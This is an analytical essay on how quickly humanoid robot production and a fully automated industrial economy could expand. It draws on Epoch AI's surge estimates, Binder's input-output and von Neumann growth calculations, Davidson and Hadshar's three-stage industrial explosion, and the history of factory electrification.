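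For humanoids, they imagine the shock coming at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. That starting point still looks realistic. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, which would reach about 220,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every nine months. Three years of wartime-style acceleration would then raise output to 10–30 million a year. However, this method favours products that were already growing quickly, and humanoid production has grown quickly from almost nothing.

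### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière's other method is to ask what manufacturers would need. Building a new robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 regardless of cost. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, but converting a car plant can be much quicker. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. China's speed matters most now, because Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

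To estimate how much factory space 10 million humanoids a year would need, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility. They assume it will make 60% of its planned 10,000 robots a year. That is 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car factory. At RoboFab's assumed rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

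These numbers assume a target that RoboFab is far from reaching. It currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year and would have to become at least 12 times as productive to meet the target. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. At the same ratio of staff to floor space, the 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers. That is still a modest number for such an important industry, so labour is unlikely to limit production.

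Parts are a more serious problem. An actuator, the unit that moves a robot's joint, usually contains a motor and a reducer, a set of precise gears that lowers the motor's speed to increase its turning force. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if robot makers bought all of it.

| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (for example, in thighs) | 500,000 |
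| Cycloidal reducers (for example, in elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for example, in wrists) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Bearings, batteries, cameras and ordinary motion sensors are plentiful enough for far more robots than this. The limit from reducers was about 30 times humanoid output in 2025 but is only 10 times output in 2026. This limit also assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. If all the extra reducers were strain wave reducers, today's supply would be enough for only about 200,000 of these robots a year. However, robots can often do warehouse work with simple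 grippers, and better software can make up for some of the missing dexterity.

Reducer factories do not need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip plants, so manufacturers can expand them faster. Existing plans should double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output by 10 to 30 times, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

Their estimates do not cover the magnets that the motors need. Evidence Engineering's newsletter *Humanoid Robots in 2026* reports that Elon Musk told investors in 2025 that China's export controls on rare-earth magnets were limiting production of Optimus. American manufacturers would struggle to avoid such controls, since even parts made in the United States rely heavily on Chinese components and materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. The processors that robots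 need to run AI could also become scarce, because new chip plants take so long to build.

All such estimates are rough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robot parts, because there is no standard parts list and data on suppliers are poor.

### How many robots by 2030?

Because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, Denain and Rivière's final estimate for humanoids is lower than the 10–30 million suggested by past surges. These are yearly rates of production at the end of 2030:

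| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production could increase soonest. During the war in Ukraine, small workshops raised drone output to over 2 million a year without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière give only a range based on past surges, 150–600 million a year, that covers both wheeled robots and drones. They give no range for robot arms, but if production doubled every 10–16 months from the end of 2027, it would reach roughly 3–8 million arms a year.

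Binder cites Epoch AI for 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 and for doubling times of 10–16 months in mature categories. The doubling times are correct but do not apply to humanoids. The 5–15 million is how many humanoids a greatly expanded supply of reducers could support. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories could actually make fewer, 5–10 million if all goes well. Both humanoid estimates assume that demand surges by the end of 2027, so mass production will come later if capable robots do.

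### Could car factories make a billion?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd reached a figure about a hundred times higher. The world makes around 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If converted car factories produced half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that reaching that rate might take less than five years.

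Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Before the Second World War, an aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car, according to Brian Potter's history of wartime production, quoted in New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024). A robot has many more precise joints per kilogram than a car. Estimates based on floor space are much lower than those based on weight. At Denain and Rivière's densities, the factories that make 90 million cars could make about 80 million humanoids. A billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now.

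A commenter on Todd's article argued that suppliers usually limit production more than assembly plants do and that every robot would need careful testing and calibration, and guessed that scaling up would take 20 years. Todd's own figure without converted car plants is similar. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years with yearly doubling. Reaching a billion in five years would require doubling about every three and a half months. Even synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Epoch AI's comparison, took more than five months to double.

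The world's existing stock of robots, mostly factory arms, has grown far more slowly, most recently taking six years to double (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025, *The Industrial Explosion*). This is weak evidence of how fast manufacturers could expand, because demand was limited. Ordinary industrial arms cannot see or adapt, so engineers have to program every movement in advance, which often costs too much to be worthwhile.

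Demand for better robots might also build gradually. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well but had not spread everywhere six years later, probably because they needed human maintenance and earned thin profits. If the first capable humanoids break down often, companies will order fewer of them and the sudden shock that Epoch AI describes will not happen.

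### Wartime aircraft and electric cars

The United States made aircraft largely by hand before the war. Its output of military aircraft then rose as follows, in round numbers:

| Year | Aircraft | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | – |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 times |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 times |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 times |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 times |

The count understates growth in the later years because the aircraft got bigger. Output by weight rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, according to another extract from Potter in Slackfeed's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024). That is six doublings in five years, or one every ten months. Employment in airframe factories rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943, and engine makers enlarged their factories from 1.7 million square feet to 75 million by the end of the war.

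Even so, production fell short of President Roosevelt's targets of 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. New plants took time to reach full output. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in spring 1941 and completed its first bomber there in autumn 1942, but did not reach the planned rate of about one an hour until 1944. A robot factory might similarly open within a year but take another year or two to reach full output.

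Electric cars are a peacetime comparison. World sales, including plug-in hybrids, rose from roughly 120,000 in 2012 to just over 10 million in 2022, doubling about every 19 months. Davidson and Hadshar give a similar doubling time of about two years for electric cars, smartphones and solar panels.

| | US military aircraft | Electric cars | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting output | 6,000 in 1940 | 120,000 in 2012 | 50,000 in 2026 |
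| Idle labour | About one in seven US workers unemployed in 1940 | Little, but car workers could switch | Little, but the industry needs fewer workers |
| Existing suppliers | Few for aircraft, but a large car industry | Most car parts, and batteries from electronics makers | Plenty of batteries and cameras, few precise reducers |
| State direction | Government paid for plants, rationed materials and stopped car production | Subsidies and emissions rules | Strong support in China, no rationing |

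Aircraft makers had advantages that robot makers would lack. The government guaranteed their sales and could take metal and machine tools away from other industries. China's government gives humanoid start-ups "massive state support" under its plan for 2026–2030, according to Fortune (2026), but this is far from a war economy. Humanoid production would also have to grow much more, 200-fold to reach 10 million a year, compared with 16-fold for aircraft from their 1940 output.

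Electric cars are closer to robots in starting output and scale, but they competed with petrol cars that already worked well, so demand often limited their growth. A robot that paid for itself within weeks would attract much more investment. Assuming that output of capable robots doubles every 19 to 24 months is therefore cautious. Doubling every ten months would match the growth of wartime aircraft production and would probably need extraordinary profits and government help.

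### Counting the doublings

The number of doublings between two levels of output is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Increasing output from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to 10 million a year takes log₂(200) = 7.6 doublings, and increasing it to 1 billion a year takes log₂(20,000) = 14.3.

| Yearly output | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7.6 | 7.6 years (about 2034) | 15.3 years (about 2042) |
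| 1 billion | 14.3 | 14.3 years (about 2041) | 28.6 years (about 2055) |

If true output in 2026 was 100,000, each date would come one doubling time earlier. The dates depend much more on the speed of growth than on the exact starting point.

Ordinary market forecasts, which do not assume a sudden leap in ability, mostly fall between the two columns. IDC (2026) expects shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which implies that shipments double about every 14 months. Goldman Sachs' 2024 forecast of 1.4 million a year by 2035, which Interesting Engineering also reports, implies a doubling time of 22 months.

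Output would have to grow faster to reach Epoch AI's figures. Starting from the third-quarter rate of 64,000 a year, it would have to double every 9–12 months to reach 1.5–3 million by the end of 2030, and every 7–8 months to reach 5–10 million. Humanoid output doubled about every seven months between 2025 and 2026, but it has not yet reached the level at which reducers run short. If demand surges by the end of 2027, the lower range therefore looks like the better forecast, though the upper range is possible if suppliers start expanding before the orders arrive.

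At a billion robots a year, even parts that are plentiful now would become scarce. If each robot had a 2 kWh battery, robots would use as much battery capacity as the world now makes for all purposes. The later doublings would therefore depend on mines, power stations and chip plants as well as on robot factories. Robots could shorten the doubling times by helping to build all of these, but only once large numbers of them were at work.

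If robot production reached ten million a year by doubling annually, and each robot lasted three years, about 17.5 million would be in service. Working around the clock at human speed, they could do the work of over 70 million full-time workers, a small share of the billions of people who do physical jobs.

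## How fast a fully automated industrial economy could expand

Robots that build robots also need steel, machine tools, electricity and every other input to robot factories. To estimate how fast the robots could multiply, economists have to consider all the industries that supply these inputs together. They can use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure, as Binder recounts. The American government still collects the data every five years, and its latest detailed tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

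### An economy of machines and energy

Imagine an economy that needs no workers and produces only machines and energy. Suppose that:

- Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of installed machines and uses $0.25 of energy.
- Making $1 of energy a year takes $4 of installed machines, because power stations are expensive.
- A tenth of all installed machines wear out each year.

Factories that make $100 billion of machines a year use $25 billion of energy. They contain $100 billion of machines, and the power stations that supply them contain another $100 billion. Of each year's new machines, $20 billion replace worn-out ones and $80 billion are left for expansion, so the total stock of $200 billion grows at 40% a year. If the new machines go equally to factories and power stations, output of both machines and energy grows at that rate and doubles every 1.7 years.

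No other mix of factories and power stations can sustain faster growth. A higher share of factories would leave some idle for lack of energy, and a higher share of power stations would leave some energy unused. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth rate for an economy with any number of goods. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

For a real economy, write x for the list of every industry's yearly output. Three tables describe how the industries produce it:

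- A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- B gives the goods that it must hold as capital per dollar of yearly output.
- D gives the capital that it must replace each year per dollar of output.

If people consume nothing and every industry grows at a rate g, output has to cover these three needs exactly:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. A list x that solves this equation is an eigenvector, which means that multiplying it by the matrix changes its size but not its proportions. The number by which its size changes, 1/g, is the eigenvalue. For tables like these, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue goes with a mix containing a positive amount of every good. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 2.5, so g is 0.4, and the mix has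 $4 of machines for every $1 of energy.

### From American industry to a growth rate

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies this method to 398 American industries. He takes A from the 2017 tables, and B and D from government records of what each industry owns and how fast those assets wear out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and buildings lose 2–4%. He also counts the roads, water systems and public power stations that companies rely on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

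If labour were free and plants ran the same hours as now, this economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. That is more than twice the 26.8% ceiling in the first section's example, mainly because that example included housing and other capital that people use but factories do not need.

Binder then replaces the free labour with machines that the economy has to build. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees. To estimate the computing needed to control the robots and do all other thinking, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could plausibly match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight H100 chips does the work of about 130 people and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

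The cost of robots and data centres reduces growth only from 0.61 to 0.56 a year, because together they take up about 2% of output. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.33 and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1, although Binder has written that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the human brain spans four orders of magnitude, so the estimate of computing costs could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

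Running plants for longer has a larger effect. At emergency utilisation, plants run day and night, as in wartime, stopping only for maintenance and tool changes. In continuous operation, they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. He assumes that machines wear out with age, however much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower in continuous operation.

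Rapid growth would also force companies to mine poorer deposits. The average copper ore mined has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% now. Binder estimates that by the time the economy was five times its present size, new ore would contain about 0.25%, and each tonne of copper would need twice as much mining equipment. But scarcer metals would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year, because a fast-growing economy mostly needs iron, which is plentiful.

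Oil is a harder limit because only about half of the recoverable total remains, roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with present methods would take 2,500–3,500 billion barrels. To allow for depletion and a switch to other energy sources, he doubles his estimate of the capital needed for mining, oil and gas.

The last step adds average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Companies pay for a building gradually, so a six-month average delay represents about a year of construction. The table adds these costs one at a time.

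| Growth rate per year | Current utilisation | Emergency utilisation | Continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Without consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in nine months in continuous operation. Consumption lengthens these times to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

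The last row depends on how much people choose to consume. Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate is

g = (g* − ρ)/η

Here g* is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ (rho) is how heavily the planner discounts the future, and η (eta) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When ρ is small, the planner reinvests about 1/η of output. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average η was 1.35, which implies reinvesting about three-quarters of output, compared with the fifth or so that Americans reinvest now.

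Binder thinks that competition would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much after two years. This gives rival states a good reason to save more, but voters who could become much richer immediately might not accept the extra saving.

Other rich countries have similar production methods. Assuming free labour and using less detailed tables, Binder finds rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with 0.54 for the United States. He excludes Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. He could not find reliable figures for China, which matters more than any of these countries for making robots. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its factories use more labour.

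The figure of 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. When Binder models the switch directly, using projected costs for 2030, growth before construction lags is 0.45 a year with solar panels and four-hour batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.70 using the table's allowance for the same switch. Construction lags would reduce the 0.45 and 0.50 to roughly 0.4, a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Growth with solar power may be even slower, since Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of storage would not be enough.

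### Changing how things are made

The analysis so far assumes that robots replace workers and everything else stays as it was in 2017. In later work, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if companies redesigned production around robots.

Fully automated companies would no longer need offices, human resources departments or drivers' cabs. Removing these raises growth to 0.88 a year at emergency utilisation, with construction lags included. AI might also bring average plants closer to the best ones. Because robot labour would cost only about 8% of current wages, companies could use more of it and fewer expensive machines. They could also choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. With all of these changes, growth reaches 1.28–1.41 a year.

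Older production methods might also allow faster growth. Since 1947, American companies have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate with free labour has more than halved. Binder lets the economy choose between methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, for 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare. Together with most of the other changes, this gives a growth rate of 1.69–1.84 a year. His overall range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

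Removing the offices is the safest of these changes. The limits on how much cheaper equipment could become are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of running out of resources.

Energy could cancel most of the gain. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two economies without offices, before accounting for construction lags. The one with today's energy mix can grow at 1.15 a year, while the one running on electricity from today's solar panels can grow at only 0.48. In the solar economy, the power industry needs almost 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, far longer than any other industry listed.

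Better solar equipment could remove this limit. Binder sketches very light panels, cables and batteries that would last about a year, and calculates that such a system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. It relies on new kinds of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. He also notes that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might then hold growth back more than energy does. The calculation indicates roughly what physics allows, but it's a poor guide to the first few years of automation.

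### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at a doubling time of about a year, but they expect a surge in output before robots take over. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and microphones, gives them advice and reorganises their factories.
2. Robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories.
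3. Very small machines build almost anything, and can copy themselves much faster than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, with a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling from office workers moving to manual jobs. They think this could happen within a few years.

That estimate seems too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers and own better equipment, so multiplying the factors counts some of the gain twice. Workers would also run short of machines and materials. With the production function from the first section, ten times as much effective labour raises output only 4.6-fold if capital stays the same.

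For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Robot labour and faster construction would add costs, but factories could run all night, and AI management might make them two to four times as productive. This brings the estimate to a year or less.

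The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories within weeks, at enormous cost. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about a year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory estimate, and that estimate relies on data from the same government agency as Binder's. The robot estimate is more independent, but Davidson and Hadshar trust it less.

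Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper. Judging by other industries, the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the number doubled every year at first and its growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so physical limits must eventually slow growth. Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest possible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But many industrial learning curves come from decades of slow growth, when engineers had time to improve their products. Costs might fall less per doubling if each doubling took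 only a few months.

### Why today's economy cannot start at that rate

Binder's maximum is for an economy that already makes mostly capital goods. Machinery is 17.1% of output in his fastest-growing economy at emergency utilisation, compared with 1.1% in the American economy today. Construction is 19.5% compared with 4.7%, and metals are 6.7% compared with 0.6%.

To illustrate the problem, suppose that households in the economy of machines and energy now use $20 billion of energy a year, and factories use $5 billion to make $20 billion of machines. The installed machines are worth $120 billion, so $12 billion of the new ones replace worn-out machines and $8 billion are left for expansion. Each extra $1 of machine output requires $1 of factory equipment and $1 of power station equipment. Machine output therefore starts growing at 20% a year, but energy output at only 4%. If households keep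 using the same amount of energy, the first doubling of energy output takes six years. The second takes 2.6 years, the third takes 2.1, and later ones approach the 1.7 years calculated above.

Binder first estimates the delay for a whole economy with a simple formula. Investors divert a share s of the economy's output, Y, into a new sector of automated factories. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K also grows by itself at the von Neumann rate g:

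change in K = gK + sY

If the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. This requires capital of κY, where κ (kappa) now stands for the capital-output ratio. The time it takes is

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

The table gives the result in years for κ = 3.

| Share of output diverted | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
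| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.4 |

Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the first doubling take only about three times as long, because the sector soon supplies most of its own capital. An industrial explosion could therefore begin in a small country or with a few companies, though much more slowly. The figure of 13% is an upper bound, because it is roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, and some of that spending keeps the existing economy running.

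Assuming a capital-output ratio of 3, on the other hand, is conservative. A sector that grows at 60% a year by reinvesting all of its output can need capital worth at most about 1.7 years of output. A ratio of 1.7 shortens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 3.6.

Binder's more detailed model covers 71 industries. A planner decides which to expand, but cannot reduce consumption below today's level. The planner's exact goal hardly matters because, according to the turnpike theorem, the best way to reach almost any distant target is to build the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired goods near the end.

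Binder uses energy output to track the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years energy output would take to reach each multiple of its starting level if construction took no time.

| Energy output | Free labour, current utilisation | With robot costs, current utilisation | With robot costs, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
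| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double within months because their output is small to begin with. Energy is the slowest of the important industries, partly because it is already large and households use much of it, so the planner can't redirect much to factories. Power stations also need a great deal of capital for each dollar of energy they sell.

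Construction lags and consumption add to the delay. At emergency utilisation, if the economy invests half of its output and new capital takes half a year to enter service, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If the economy invests 30% and the lag is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70% does not help, since factories cannot yet turn the extra money into machines any faster.

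Scrapping unneeded buildings and equipment would not help much either. Even if the planner can tear down any existing capital and reuse an unrealistically large part of its value, the first doubling comes a few months sooner at most. Most capital makes things that people still need, and much of what a fast-growing economy would not need is housing, which is little use for building factories.

### How much the assumptions matter

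The model starts with full automation, but only manufacturing, construction, mining and energy have to run without people. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production would greatly raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not. Jones and Tonetti are more doubtful, because growth depends on the tasks left to people, who improve slowly. If people still had to do skilled repairs or inspections, this could slow the industries that have to grow fastest.

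Starting with full automation also means that cheap, capable robots exist on the first day. At emergency utilisation, Binder's model has 20 million of them by about year four, which fits the upper range of Epoch AI's forecast for humanoid production after a surge in demand. The lower range, which seemed more likely in the previous section, would mean fewer than 10 million robots in service by then, even if output kept doubling every year.

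A planner also avoids mistakes that investors would make. It knows how much steel and electricity other industries will need in three years, and expands production of both in advance. Real turbine makers hesitate to build new factories when they doubt that a boom will last. Binder accepts that investors might be slow to redirect their money at first, but points out that the economy may have shifted towards automation and capital goods before AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

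Keeping production methods fixed probably makes the model underestimate how fast the economy could grow. When copper becomes scarce, real companies can switch to aluminium in many motors and cables, but the model can't. However, the model can also miss shortages of particular goods because it groups production into broad industries. If "machinery" has spare capacity, the planner can use it as easily for precision gears as for tractors. Binder also treats the American economy as closed when calculating the maximum rate, so the calculation uses average American production methods even for goods that the country mostly imports.

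Binder omits convex adjustment costs. If capital wears out at 8% a year, growth of 0.59 requires annual investment equal to 67% of the capital stock. With the cost function from the second section, the same spending gives growth of about 0.45 when a is one year and 0.33 when it is three, so the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 1.5 or 2.1 years. This may overstate the slowdown, because Binder already includes construction lags and some measured adjustment costs may reflect those lags. The costs would be greatest at the beginning. An industry that doubles in six months adds capital at a rate of 139% a year, for which the average surcharge is about 70% when a is one year and more than 200% when it is three.

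Given these points, five to seven years seems a better estimate than four to five for the first doubling of energy output, counting from when robots can do nearly all industrial work. The second doubling should still be much faster.

### Could chips hold everything back?

A commenter on Part 1 argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year with current technology might be very difficult. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely, but suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling, or even the first.

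Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy can compensate for longer construction times by building more chip plants. He added that he had not studied the problem in detail and that it might be hidden within a larger industry category in his tables.

Building ahead of demand works better in an economy that has been growing quickly for years than in one just starting to. A new chip plant takes four to five years to build. If demand grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, companies must start building plants now for a market that will be more than ten times as large in four years. They can do this during steady growth because chips are a small share of total spending. When rapid growth is just beginning, however, new plants will produce no chips for at least the first four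 years, no matter how much companies spend.

How severely chips would limit expansion depends mostly on how much computing each robot or automated office worker needs. At Binder's rate of 130 workers for eight chips, the 15 million or so H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025 could already do the work of about 240 million people, enough for a large industrial expansion. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's range, the same chips could replace only 2.4 million people, and chips would be a severe limit from the start. Another participant in the discussion suggested making more chips of older designs, which do not need the most advanced lithography machines. This would help if robots could run on those chips, but they use more electricity for the same work.

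### Consumers and governments

Another commenter asked who would buy all this output, since companies build factories to sell things to people and nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that countries could use almost unlimited production in an arms race, or that people might want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion.

Demand is far from satisfied. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which his transition model completes within about a decade. Lack of demand is therefore a better argument against decades of explosive growth than against the first few doublings. Weak demand could matter earlier if people lost their wages and had no share in the profits, because companies would then have fewer customers and less reason to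 invest.

Governments might also forbid or restrict the expansion. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it, but thinks stopping it would be very hard because automated factories could operate almost anywhere. A country that banned them would lose investment to its neighbours and soon be much poorer and weaker than countries that allowed them.

This argument concerns whether growth eventually happens, and is weaker over a few years. A small number of companies and countries supply the machine tools, chips and robot parts that a country needs to start, and the suppliers' governments can restrict exports. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the summary of a July 2026 interview with Binder, mentions roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. However, none of his published calculations includes regulation stricter than today's. His calculations with shorter construction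 times instead assume that AI eliminates permitting time.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about whether AI could make growth ten times faster, concludes that such growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Its main reasons for doubt include regulation and production bottlenecks. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because input-output tables are good evidence that automated industry could expand quickly but contain no information about whether engineers will manage to automate it or whether governments will let them.

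## Complementary intangible capital and the productivity J-curve

The tables behind Binder's growth rates leave out most intangible capital, such as working routines, staff skills and managers' experience running the equipment. A firm that buys a new technology usually has to replace some of this capital too, and that can take longer than installing a machine.

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI model that can assess claims. At first it helps only a little, because staff have to copy documents into it and check every answer. To get more from it, the company must tidy its records, decide which claims the model may settle alone, retrain its assessors to handle disputes, and change how managers judge the assessors' work. Staff settle no claims during the hours they spend on these changes, but the changes make the company more productive for years. Those hours are therefore an investment,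 although accountants usually record them as an ordinary wage cost.

### From line shafts to separate motors

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian, replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity.

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel usually powered everything. It turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. Belts also ran through holes in the ceiling to carry power to the floor above. All the shafts turned all day, even if workers were using only a few machines. When the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped.

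Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how American manufacturers moved away from this system. A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. For the next decade or so, most owners used motors to turn the old shafts. When a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, switched to electricity in the 1890s, it got cheaper power but kept its belts and layout. Its owners put the motors in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

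From the mid-1890s, some manufacturers arranged their machines in groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Later they gave each machine a separate motor, which engineers called unit drive. This removed the main reason for multi-storey factories, which was to keep every machine close to the engine. Those factories had needed floors strong enough to carry heavy machinery. Manufacturers could now build light single-storey plants, place machines in the order of the work, and run cranes through the space where the belts had been.

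The table combines Devine's figures with the motor capacity listed in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. Both productivity columns use 1879 as the base year (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
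| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from 5% to more than half, yet output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year and output per unit of capital fell. In the 1920s, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year and output per unit of capital rose by half. David and Wright find that output per combined unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

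David statistically attributed about half of this acceleration to the growth of motor capacity. That does not prove that new layouts caused it, because wages had also risen after mass immigration ended, which gave employers another reason to save labour. But Devine's figures for engine and motor capacity suggest that factories were changing how they used power. Horsepower per unit of capital hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by more than a third in ten years. Separate motors would have this effect, because each must be strong enough for its machine's heaviest work, while a shared engine only has to meet the total demand at any moment.

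David's main explanation for the delay was that manufacturers had little reason to scrap old plants that still worked. The first industries to reorganise were growing quickly and needed new plants anyway.

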